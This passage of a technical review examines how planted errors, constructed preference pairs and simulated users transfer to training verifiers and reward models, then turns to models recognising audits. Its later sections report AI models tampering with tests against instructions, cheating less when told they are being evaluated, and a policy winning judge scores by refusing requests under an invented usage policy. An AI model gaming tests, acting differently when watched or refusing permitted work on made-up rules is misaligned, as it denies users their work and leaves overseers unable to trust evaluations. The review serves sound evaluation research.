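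Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters to detect these mismatches. They read about 2,000 real mismatches and derived 28 categories of error from them. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 inject errors of each type into 17,825 correct translations. They discarded statements that did not compile and had the same model reclassify the remaining errors, which left 52,521 flawed statements. In a manual check of 200, 98% had the right label.

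The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.88 on held-out injected errors, but 0.60 and 0.50 on two collections of natural mismatches, ConsistencyCheck and EPLA. These figures exaggerate the drop because F1 depends on how common errors are. About three-quarters of the statements in the injected test set are flawed, so a program that labelled every statement "flawed" would score about 0.86. Only about a third are flawed in the natural collections, where the same program would score about 0.5.

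Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on this proportion. Wang and colleagues report recall, and the false-alarm rates below are calculated from their accuracy, precision and recall. The untrained model is Qwen3-8B, which they used as the base for their own model.

| Test set | Origin of errors | Recall, untrained | Recall, trained | False alarms, untrained | False alarms, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
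| FormalRx-Test | Injected | 87% | 84% | 66% | 18% |
| ConsistencyCheck | Natural | 64% | 65% | 32% | 27% |
| EPLA | Natural | 53% | 49% | 25% | 21% |

Averaging the accuracy on flawed and correct statements gives each kind equal weight. By this measure, training added 22 percentage points on injected errors, 3 on ConsistencyCheck and almost nothing on EPLA. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained more: 29 points on injected errors and about 10 on each natural collection. Training on injected errors may have taught the smallest model the basics of a task that the larger one could already do, without teaching either much about natural mistakes.

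Nearly all of the larger model's improvement on injected errors came from fewer false alarms. The model may have learned what a faithful translation looks like. It may also have partly learned to recognise Claude's rewriting, because Claude had edited all the flawed statements and none of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues did not test for this second possibility.

EPLA, one of the two natural collections, has known labelling errors in its source material, which would hide some of the benefit of training. Both collections also cover different mathematics from the training set, so they differ from it in more than the origin of their errors.

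General-purpose models now perform comparably to evaluators trained for a single task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no special training, scored 0.880 on the injected test set, while the specialised model scored 0.881. On ConsistencyCheck, GPT-5-mini found 68% of the natural mismatches with a false-alarm rate of about 8%, better than the specialised model on both measures.

### Process reward models on natural and planted errors

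A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Two widely used benchmarks for these models differ in where their errors come from. ProcessBench contains 3,400 cases, mostly language models' solutions to mathematics problems. Human experts marked the first wrong step or confirmed that there was none. In *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions to include errors. Volunteers checked a tenth of the 6,216 cases and accepted the changes as correct in more than 92% of that sample.

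*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the same models on both benchmarks. These models were trained on solutions written by language models and labeled by people or automated estimates. Their scores therefore show how evaluators trained mostly on natural errors perform on planted ones, the reverse of the previous experiments.

| Process reward model | ProcessBench (natural errors) | PRMBench (planted errors) |
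|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 |
| PathFinder-PRM-7B | 69.5 | 67.7 |
| PathFinder-PRM-7B-PRM800K | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 58.5 | 58.3 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 41.0 | 60.0 |
| Math-PSA-7B | 40.3 | 52.3 |
| Llemma-PRM800K-7B | 38.4 | 52.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| RLHFlow-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 54.4 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 26.6 | 54.2 |

The two columns use different scales, so their scores aren't directly comparable. ProcessBench combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, and a model gets credit for a flawed solution only if it finds the first error. PRMBench scores every step, and random guessing gets about 50.

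The rankings are safer to compare. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between performance on natural and planted errors is about 0.79, but most of this comes from the gap between strong and weak models. Among the bottom six in the table, the correlation is only about 0.14. Planted errors can therefore distinguish a strong process reward model from a weak one, but they are a poor guide to which of two weak models will do better on natural errors.

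The benchmarks differ in other ways that could affect the rankings. PRMBench solutions average 13.4 steps, against 7.1 in ProcessBench. PRMBench also counts redundant or circular steps as errors, even if they are true. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 78.5 on false statements made with high confidence but 49.0 on redundant steps. An average over these categories partly measures whether a model's definition of an error matches the benchmark's.

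Some models may also have seen the unaltered solutions in training. Song and colleagues took them from both the training and test portions of PRM800K, a large set of human-labelled solutions that several of the models in the table trained on. A model that has memorised the original could find the altered step by comparison, or approve it because the rest of the solution matches.

Song and colleagues also tested whether models that score well on planted errors are better at choosing the best of eight complete answers. Across seven models, they found essentially no relationship between the two. But all seven chose answers almost equally well, so their benchmark scores had little difference to predict. The paper also reports two conflicting benchmark scores for one of the models, Skywork-PRM-7B (65.1 and 36.2), which makes the correlation less trustworthy.

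Several models did poorly on planted errors because they approved almost everything. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B accepted 95% of correct steps but caught only 13% of wrong ones. Testing it only on correct steps would not have revealed the problem.

### Generated tests as verifiers

Developers who train models to write code often use tests as the verifier. A language model invents a problem and writes solutions and unit tests for it, and the developers keep only the solutions that pass. These tests can reject correct code or accept faulty code, because the model may have got the expected result wrong.

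In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) studied how such filtering affects a model trained on the surviving solutions. Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one raised the trained model's success rate on standard benchmarks by about three percentage points. Requiring three or four tests lowered it again. The stricter filters also removed a disproportionate share of the harder problems.

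If each test has an independent 10% chance of being wrong in a way that rejects correct code, a correct solution survives one test 90% of the time and four tests 66% of the time. If the chance is 20% for harder problems, where the model is more likely to get the expected result wrong, only 41% of their correct solutions survive four tests. Every extra test shifts the remaining data towards easy problems. These error rates are illustrative, and Gureja and colleagues' experiments on the number of tests don't measure how much correct code the filters rejected.

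Gureja and colleagues compared training a model only on solutions that passed every test with training it on solutions that passed at least 70% of them. The looser rule made the model worse when the tests were simple, because it let in faulty solutions, but better when the tests targeted unusual inputs and neglected parts of the code. Correctness still mattered, since models trained on correct solutions did about three points better than models trained on incorrect solutions to the same problems.

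The quality of the tests had a larger effect than their number. Tests written to target the weak spots of a candidate solution the writer could see improved the trained model by about three points over simple tests. Giving the test writer several solutions and asking for tests that at least one of them would fail added another point. This method focuses on cases that current judgements get wrong or leave undecided.

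### Which features of inserted errors predict transfer

How closely inserted errors resemble real ones is a weak predictor of transfer. The injected errors in arithmetic and in formal statements were both modelled on real mistakes, yet most of the benefit did not carry over. A better predictor is whether the inserted errors fall where the evaluator's judgement is unreliable. OpenAI's contractors tried to achieve this by inserting bugs that a critic sometimes missed, and the company updated that critic twice during collection. The approach is promising, but McAleese and colleagues did not compare critics trained with and without this requirement, so how much it contributed to their results on natural bugs is unknown.

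The variety of injected errors also matters. In the Sudoku experiment, Wu and colleagues first injected only illegal moves, and the models learned no error correction. The models learned to correct injected errors only after the researchers also injected legal moves that the grid did not yet force.

Natural errors can also lack variety. Pala and colleagues added 50,000 examples from a weaker model, Mistral-7B, to about 350,000 mainly from a version of GPT-4. Scores rose from 65.2 to 69.5 on ProcessBench and from 65.0 to 67.7 on PRMBench. Using 200,000 Mistral examples instead did not improve scores further. Pala and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's mistakes exposed the evaluator to common failures missing from the original data, though the new examples also had a different kind of label.

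Errors written by a language model can still be unrealistic. In early trials, Wu and colleagues found that models often generated text announcing the mistake or made one that looked unnatural. Careful instructions and filtering can remove the obvious failures, as in the work on formal statements, but they mainly ensure that the label is right. Checking whether the policy would have made the same mistake requires a sample of the policy's own errors.

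For tasks with a checkable final answer, developers can train verifiers on the policy's own errors. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined a fifth of the human step labels in PRM800K with a larger set of solutions labelled only for whether the final answer was correct. Their model scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.3 when trained on the step labels alone and 56.2 when trained on the final-answer labels alone. The method allows for solutions that contain an error and later repair it, which a final-answer label alone can't reveal.

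Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained an evaluator without ground-truth labels. They used a language model's probabilities to estimate where the first error was in model-written solutions, considering many solutions together. The evaluator trained on these estimates located first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model did when it judged solutions one at a time. The errors in the training data are natural, but the labels are only the language model's estimates.

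## Reward models and value learners trained on constructed preferences

Many outputs, such as advice or a short story, contain no wrong step for a verifier to find, so developers usually use reward models to judge them. People can mark the better answer in each training pair, or developers can construct the pairs so that they know in advance which answer is better.

### Pairs with an intended winner

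In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) built such pairs from real users' requests. A language model first answered the request. It then rewrote the request into a closely related one with a different meaning and wrote a good answer to the new version, which became the losing answer to the original request. If the user had asked for a vegetarian lasagne, for example, the loser might be an excellent recipe for lasagne with beef. Because the loser is well written, an evaluator has to notice that it answers the wrong question. An evaluator trained on these pairs scored 83.8% on RewardBench, a widely used set of answer pairs, compared with 80.7% for one trained on pairs in which the model had been asked to write a bad answer.

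The intended winner isn't always better, because the rewritten request may mean nearly the same as the original, or the answer to the original may be poor. To remove some of these wrongly labelled pairs, Wang and colleagues had the current evaluator write up to 15 judgments of each pair. They kept one that picked the intended winner, or dropped the pair if none did. They then trained on the remaining judgments and repeated the process with the improved evaluator. This filter also removes correctly labelled pairs that the evaluator always gets wrong, and those may be the ones it most needs to learn from.

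For questions with a checkable answer, developers can pair a right answer with a wrong one. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge on 17,000 pairs made by rewriting requests and 5,000 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. In the mathematics pairs, an answer key supplied the label and the wrong solution was a model's failed attempt, so the errors are natural. The judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the verdict matches the label.

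Researchers can also use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It scores both answers in a pair and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. Its preferences are the planted ground truth, correct by definition, so researchers can label any number of pairs and measure exactly how far a smaller evaluator departs from them. The results apply to people only to the extent that people judge answers as the gold model does.

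A standard reward model gives each answer y to a request x a score r(x, y). Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, give the usual training loss, which is the average over all pairs of

log(1 + exp(r(x, y_rejected) − r(x, y_chosen))).

The loss for a pair is about 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. The loss assumes people choose by the same Bradley–Terry–Luce formula as the simulated users described earlier, with these scores in place of the weighted features.

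Constructed labels change what a model learns from this loss. If 75% of people prefer one answer, the average loss is lowest when that answer's score leads by log 3, or about 1.1. In a constructed pair the same answer always wins, so the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, and the model ends up more certain than people's choices justify. Training also adjusts the model less for pairs it already separates, with an adjustment about 1/28 as strong at a lead of 4 as at a tie. If an obvious feature separates most of the constructed pairs, those pairs soon have little effect on training.

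### Scores against human preferences

Neither Self-Taught Evaluators nor J1 used human preference labels in training, so their results on human-labelled benchmarks are among the best evidence that constructed preferences transfer. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

| Evaluator | RewardBench | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator, 70B | 75.4% → 88.3% | MT-Bench: 77.8% → 78.9% |
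| | | HelpSteer2: 65.5% → 71.0% |
| J1, 8B | 69.5% → 85.7% | PPE Preference: 56.4% → 60.3% |
| J1, 70B | 85.4% → 93.3% | PPE Preference: 65.9% → 66.3% |

Every score rose, but the gains on human preferences were much smaller, ranging from about a twentieth to less than half of the gain on RewardBench. PPE Preference contains about 10,200 choices made by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. With that many pairs, the larger J1 model's gain of 0.4 points is within sampling error.

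Part of the gap probably arises because RewardBench resembles the training data. Malik and colleagues report that its "Chat Hard" category includes off-topic answers produced by rewriting the request, the same method used to make the Self-Taught Evaluator's training pairs. That evaluator gained 25 points on Chat Hard and less than 3 on reasoning. It also gained 22 points on safety, so the resemblance doesn't explain everything. Whitehouse and colleagues chose the final version of each J1 model by its RewardBench score, which further favours that benchmark.

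Human preferences also leave less room for improvement, because people disagree. Annotators of one widely used set of helpfulness comparisons agreed with each other only 63% of the time. The best evaluator Whitehouse and colleagues list for PPE Preference scored 68.3%, so a large gain is unlikely for a model that starts at 65.9%. On the half of PPE that has checkable answers, the larger J1 model rose from 65.7% to 72.9%. It gained 13 points on mathematics, which was in its training data, and 5 to 7 points on science, coding, general knowledge and instruction-following. Training on constructed pairs seems to have improved its ability to judge correctness more than its ability to predict human preferences.

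*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic preferences at equal cost. The researchers estimated that a human-labelled pair costs about $1.30 and a synthetic helpfulness pair about one cent. One language model wrote both answers in each synthetic pair, and another picked the winner by taking the majority of 32 votes. The researchers trained three policies of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the pairs, without a separate reward model. At budgets from $100 to $1,000, synthetic pairs did at least as well as human ones on helpfulness. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three policies beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summarisation.

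However, a language model judged the results, and it may favor the same kinds of output as the model that labelled the synthetic pairs. Banerjee and colleagues compared its judgments with those of two human annotators on 50 comparisons per task, and it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. But both annotators were co-authors of the paper, and on summaries they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. A check this small could easily miss a preference shared only by the models.

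In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used human judges to test whether training an image generator on coloured shapes improved its images for natural prompts. Their program draws a random scene of shapes, lists the relations that hold in it, and turns some of them into a request, such as three red circles to the left of two blue squares. Because the request describes an existing scene, it is known to be possible, and a second program checks the pixels of each image the generator makes in response. After training on shapes alone, the generator had a 71.6% win rate against its original version when annotators compared their images for 160 natural prompts.

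The skill that transferred here was the generator's. The evaluator was an exact program that never scored a natural image. It checked only what its rules covered, and for one natural prompt the trained generator drew a vase as a flat shape with no shading.

### The drop on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025, uses mostly unpublished requests from real users. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Some of the drop comes from the format. Guessing scores 50% on the original, where models choose between two answers, but 25% on most of the new version, where they choose among four. If an evaluator prefers the correct answer to any single wrong one 90% of the time, it would prefer it to all three wrong ones about 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent, a drop of 17 points with no harder questions. The comparisons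 aren't independent, because they share the same correct answer, so the real effect of the format is probably smaller.

The scores by category are more informative about planting. The highest-scoring reward model, excluding general-purpose chatbots, got 95% in the Focus category, where the wrong answers come from rewritten requests. It got 70% in mathematics and 37% in following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. The wrong answers in both of these categories are models' own failures. The categories also differ in subject, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of planting alone. But a reward model can evidently be excellent at spotting constructed off-topic answers and still miss many natural errors.

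### Optimising against the evaluator

These benchmark scores measure how well an evaluator judges a fixed set of answers. When a policy trains on the evaluator's judgments, its answers shift towards whatever the evaluator overrates.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but has a feature that makes the evaluator score it above every good answer. On a fixed test set, this flaw would barely affect accuracy. But if a system generates n answers and returns the highest-scoring one, it returns a bad one about 1% of the time for n = 10, 10% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000.

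Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised answers against the smaller models, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's own score kept rising. When they picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed the curve

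d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual ones, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. Larger reward models and more training pairs gave better gold scores.

Simple random noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the smaller model's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed with equal variance. The gold score would then rise by half a point on average for each extra point on the smaller model, rather than fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or optimisation exploits the errors in some other way.

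More labels help, but with quickly diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that a curve based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, fits its results well in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the full range of the main experiment, multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Suppose a verifier accepts a share ρ⁺ of incorrect answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones, both at random. The average difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers then shrinks from 1 to

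J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

As long as J is positive, correct answers still receive higher rewards on average, so the policy usually learns more slowly but in the right direction. In one of the studies, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and a policy still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without any flips.

Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are far more damaging. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it. In another study, training a judge on strings that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. A new search still found strings that the retrained judge wrongly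 accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

An evaluator's accuracy before training is only a rough guide to how well it will train a policy. Gupta and Joshi's review cites a study in which judges with accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. Smaller differences in accuracy are a less reliable guide. Even a verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker improved the policy by only 0.8 points more. The review mostly leaves out reward models trained on preferences, and 44 of its 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

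Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with performance at picking the best of 16 answers. In reinforcement learning, however, reward models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark trained similarly good policies. Some of the top-scoring ones did poorly because they were built from a different base model than the policy.

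Even a high score from the gold model can be misleading. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to reproduce the scores of gpt-oss-120b, their gold judge. Some of the small judges reasoned before scoring and others didn't, but after training both kinds matched the gold judge about equally closely on a fixed test set. But when the judges were used to provide rewards, policies trained with the non-reasoning judges showed the familiar rise and fall in gold score, while those trained with the reasoning judges reached very high gold scores.

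The policies did so by refusing the user's request, citing an invented usage policy that seemed to forbid it, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. A small model using the same trick won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against a stronger model on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. By the experiment's standard, the reasoning judges had transferred well because they had learned the gold judge's preferences, including mistakes such as rewarding a refusal when a user had asked for a story.

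Policies can exploit reward models trained on either human choices or constructed pairs. Constructed pairs also have the weakness that they contain only the kinds of bad answer the construction produces, and a policy will find other kinds during training. Labelling the policy's new answers as it trains can cover some of these.

### Learning values from simulated people

To work back from choices to what a person wants, a value learner needs a model of how people choose. In the most common one, the probability of choosing an option a is proportional to exp(β × value):

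P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ_b exp(β·V(b)).

Here V(a) is the value of option a to the person, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and when β is very large the person almost always picks the best option.

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula with β added, and the log-odds of choosing A over B are β·(V(A) − V(B)). A simulated person with β = 1 who values A 0.3 more than B chooses A about 57% of the time. With more choices, the observed share approaches the true probability, and its log-odds approach the planted difference of 0.3. The learner can recover this difference because it inverts the same formula that generated the choices. If β is unknown, the learner can still recover the values up to a scale factor, so the ranking is still right.

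Now suppose a real person has the same values, but B is the default, such as a box already ticked on a form. If people's tendency to leave defaults alone adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing B, the log-odds of choosing A become 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the person picks A only 45% of the time. A learner that assumes the standard model infers that B is worth 0.2 more than A, which reverses the true ranking.

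More data makes this worse. The learner's chance of ranking A first through luck falls from about 16% after 100 choices to less than one in a thousand after 1,000.

Changing the experiment does help. If A is the default in half of the choices, the log-odds of choosing it are 0.8 in that half and −0.2 in the other, which average to the true 0.3. But someone has to suspect that the default affects choices and be able to change it. Changing the default also won't separate an option's value from a bias that always goes with that option, like the familiarity of a well-known brand.

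### What choices cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this problem is general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. In the example, a person who picks A 45% of the time may slightly prefer B and have no bias, may prefer A but lean towards the default, or may even prefer A but tend to choose whatever is worse.

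Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't identify their values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The true account of a person's values and biases can't be much simpler than their behaviour, because it has to generate that behaviour. But adding a few lines to a description of the behaviour gives an absurd account, such as that the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake, so absurd accounts are about as simple as any account can be. Ruling them out requires an assumption about how people make mistakes, which can't come from observing more choices. In a simulation, the experimenter writes the planner that turns values into choices, so the learner's assumption can be true by construction.

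Even with the right planner, some differences between reward functions remain hidden. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which reward functions each type of data fails to distinguish. For example, choices can reveal that a bet on a fair coin is worth 5 on average without revealing how much each outcome is worth. Heads could be worth 10 and tails 0, or the reverse. Both possibilities predict the same choices about that bet, but they lead to different advice if the coin is replaced with a biased one.

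*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies how wrong the assumed planner can be. A learner that assumes the standard model can still identify the best actions if the person takes them more often than any others, even if the model's exact probabilities are wrong. In the example, a default bias of 0.2 would meet this condition because the person would still choose A more often than B, but a bias of 0.5 would not.

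The common models are much more sensitive to wrong assumptions about how heavily a person discounts the future. Suppose X is worth 10 today and Y is worth 12 but arrives in a year. Someone who discounts by 30% a year treats Y as worth 8.4 and tends to choose X. A learner that assumes a 5% discount infers from those choices that Y is worth about 8.8, so it would recommend X even if both were available today.

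### Comparing simulated and real judges

Language models can simulate people's judgments without an explicit formula for choice, but the results don't always match what people choose. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model trained on 160,800 human comparisons. In 26% of pairs, the trained model still gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo assess the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with them both before and after that training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with them both times.

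Some of those human labels may be mistakes or close calls, in which case the two models could be right. But if the people meant what they chose, both models misjudge their preferences in the same cases, and testing the reward model against a simulated judge would hide many of its errors. Asking the same people to choose again or explain their choices might help distinguish these possibilities, which agreement between the two models can't do.

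A simulation can also match the majority while misrepresenting everyone who disagrees. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes an attempt to simulate individuals instead. The researchers collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, each of whom judged 100 pairs for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Each simulated annotator can therefore be compared with the person it is meant to copy. But even a perfect match would only show that the simulation makes the same choices as that person, including biased ones.

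### Why failures with planted values are informative

Planted values are still useful because they test a learner under favourable conditions. If a learner can't recover the values of simulated people who follow its own model of choice, it has a bug, too little data or badly chosen questions. Real people are unlikely to be easier to learn from. Experimenters can also plant biases. They could give simulated users a default bias of 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.5, and see at what level the learner's ranking reverses. With real people, they would know neither the size of the bias nor the correct ranking.

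The same reasoning supports experiments with gold reward models. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the labels were plentiful and perfectly consistent, but too much optimisation still lowered the gold score. Human labels are scarcer and noisier, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear with them. Researchers had often seen it with human labels before anyone measured it this way.

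A learner can occasionally fail because of the simulation itself, for instance if the simulated labels are so consistent that a reward model becomes overconfident. Successes warrant more caution than failures, because a learner that uses the same model of how people choose as the simulation hasn't been tested on whether that model fits real people.

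## When the model being judged recognises the planted task

A planted task can change the behaviour it is meant to measure if the model recognises it. Suppose a developer wants labelled examples of a coding model cheating, and builds a software project with a test that no honest fix can pass. If the model detects that the project is artificial and therefore doesn't cheat, the label "did not cheat" is correct for that run but misleading about what the model does in ordinary use. An evaluator trained on thousands of such runs would have accurate labels but almost no examples of the cheating it needs to catch.

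As with solvers, running the policy and checking whether it cheats is a way to test whether a task was planted or arose naturally. The policy can therefore cheat at different rates on planted and natural tasks only if something distinguishes them, such as a trace of how they were made or an unusual subject.

### Realism win rate

Petri is an AI agent that audits other models. It invents a scenario, plays the user, simulates the results of the target model's actions and records what the target does. By default, it also writes the target's system prompt, tool descriptions and any code the target works on. This invented material often contains signs that the scenario is a test.

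Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily a language model judge can tell audits from real use. The judge reads two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and picks the one that looks more real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. If the judge could not tell the two apart, the rate would be about 50%.

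The researchers, who worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, used five scenarios designed to reveal reward hacking, which here meant tampering with tests instead of fixing the code. Each scenario contained a real bug and a test with an impossible requirement, and the user told the target model not to change the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, served as auditor, target and judge. The judge compared each audit with 25 transcripts of the first author's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

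Across 50 audits, the default version of Petri had an average realism win rate of 4.6%. When the auditor had a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt, the rate rose to 32.8%. One scenario, for example, could use a real bug from the plotting library Matplotlib. Less closely matched codebases worked only slightly worse.

These win rates also imply a minimum distance between audits and the real transcripts. If the total variation distance between them is δ, no judge can pick the real transcript from a pair more often than

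1 − (1 − δ)²/2.

The judge was right 95.4% of the time with default audits and 67.2% of the time with the improved ones. Taken at face value, these figures imply that δ is at least about 0.70 and 0.19, respectively. A better judge might find a larger difference, so a high win rate doesn't prove that a test is undetectable. Some of the difference may also come from subject matter, because the real transcripts came from one person's low-stakes work.

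The judge's written reasoning gives some idea of what it detected. In default audits, the reasoning often described the scenario as too clean. Using real resources made this much rarer but made mentions of inconsistent tool results slightly more common, probably because the auditor had to keep track of a more complicated project.

A realistic setting helps little when the scenario itself is suspicious. Kissane and colleagues also tested a scenario in which the target learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Even with real resources, the win rate was near zero against a mixture of real coding sessions and chatbot conversations. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources raised it further to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real but harmful conversations for tests. A realistic setting does least to allay suspicion in harmful situations,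 which are the ones developers most want labels for.

### The unchanged hack rate

The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 hacked the tests. This is some evidence that the artificial setting had not greatly reduced the model's hacking in these scenarios. A stronger conclusion would be hard to draw from 50 audits per condition, because if the hack rate was near 50%, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points would not be statistically significant.

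The target may also still have recognised the improved audits as tests, since the judge identified them two-thirds of the time. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is, or isn't, being tested. In that case, making an obvious test merely suspicious could have no effect, while making it fully convincing would. When they repeated the experiment with an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hacking rose slightly in the more realistic audits, but the margins of error were wide.

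In any case, the hack rate in these audits is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. If the target behaved well by asking about the impossible test, the auditor was instructed to try other wordings until the target hacked, which real users don't usually do.

### Recognition in newer models

Newer models show more signs of recognising tests. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

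That figure doesn't measure how well the model can tell tests from real use, because a model that said every task might be a test would also score highly. Measuring this also requires the rate on natural tasks. In a small measurement of that rate, Kissane and colleagues gave two older models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the opening messages of real harmful conversations. The models mentioned being tested in about 1% of their responses.

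A model may also consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure the link by having an investigator review transcripts of Mythos 5.2's audits with access to the model's internal activity. A judge then scored how far the activity connected recognition of a test to a particular choice. The score indicated such a connection in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit results for the effect of recognition.

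A more direct approach is to change what the model is told and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating, with and without a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

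Even the 34% may be too low an estimate of what Fable 5.2 would do if it suspected nothing. Let r be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, h₁ its cheating rate in those runs and h₀ its rate in the others. The observed rate is

r·h₁ + (1 − r)·h₀.

The same overall cheating rate of 34% could arise from different values of h₀, the rate in runs the model did not recognise as tests. If the model recognised none of the original runs, h₀ would be 34%. If it recognised half of them and cheated in 7% of that half, h₀ would be 61%.

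In peralice's wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a control task that had exploitable flaws and had not been built as a honeypot, and peralice's impression was that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the impression is right, a developer who labelled the honeypot runs would wrongly conclude that Fable 5.2 was far more honest than Opus 5.5, even if every label were correct.

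### Guessing what a test is for

Recognition doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations.

Hsu and Arnesen think the models may have misunderstood what the evaluations were testing. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the right purpose or a wrong one changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions.

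This seems to conflict with the large drop in Fable 5.2's cheating, but the line peralice added included a hint about the test's purpose as well as saying that there was a test. A model told that a benchmark measures its behaviour has more information than one told only that it is being evaluated. The studies also used different models, so the wording may not fully explain the difference.

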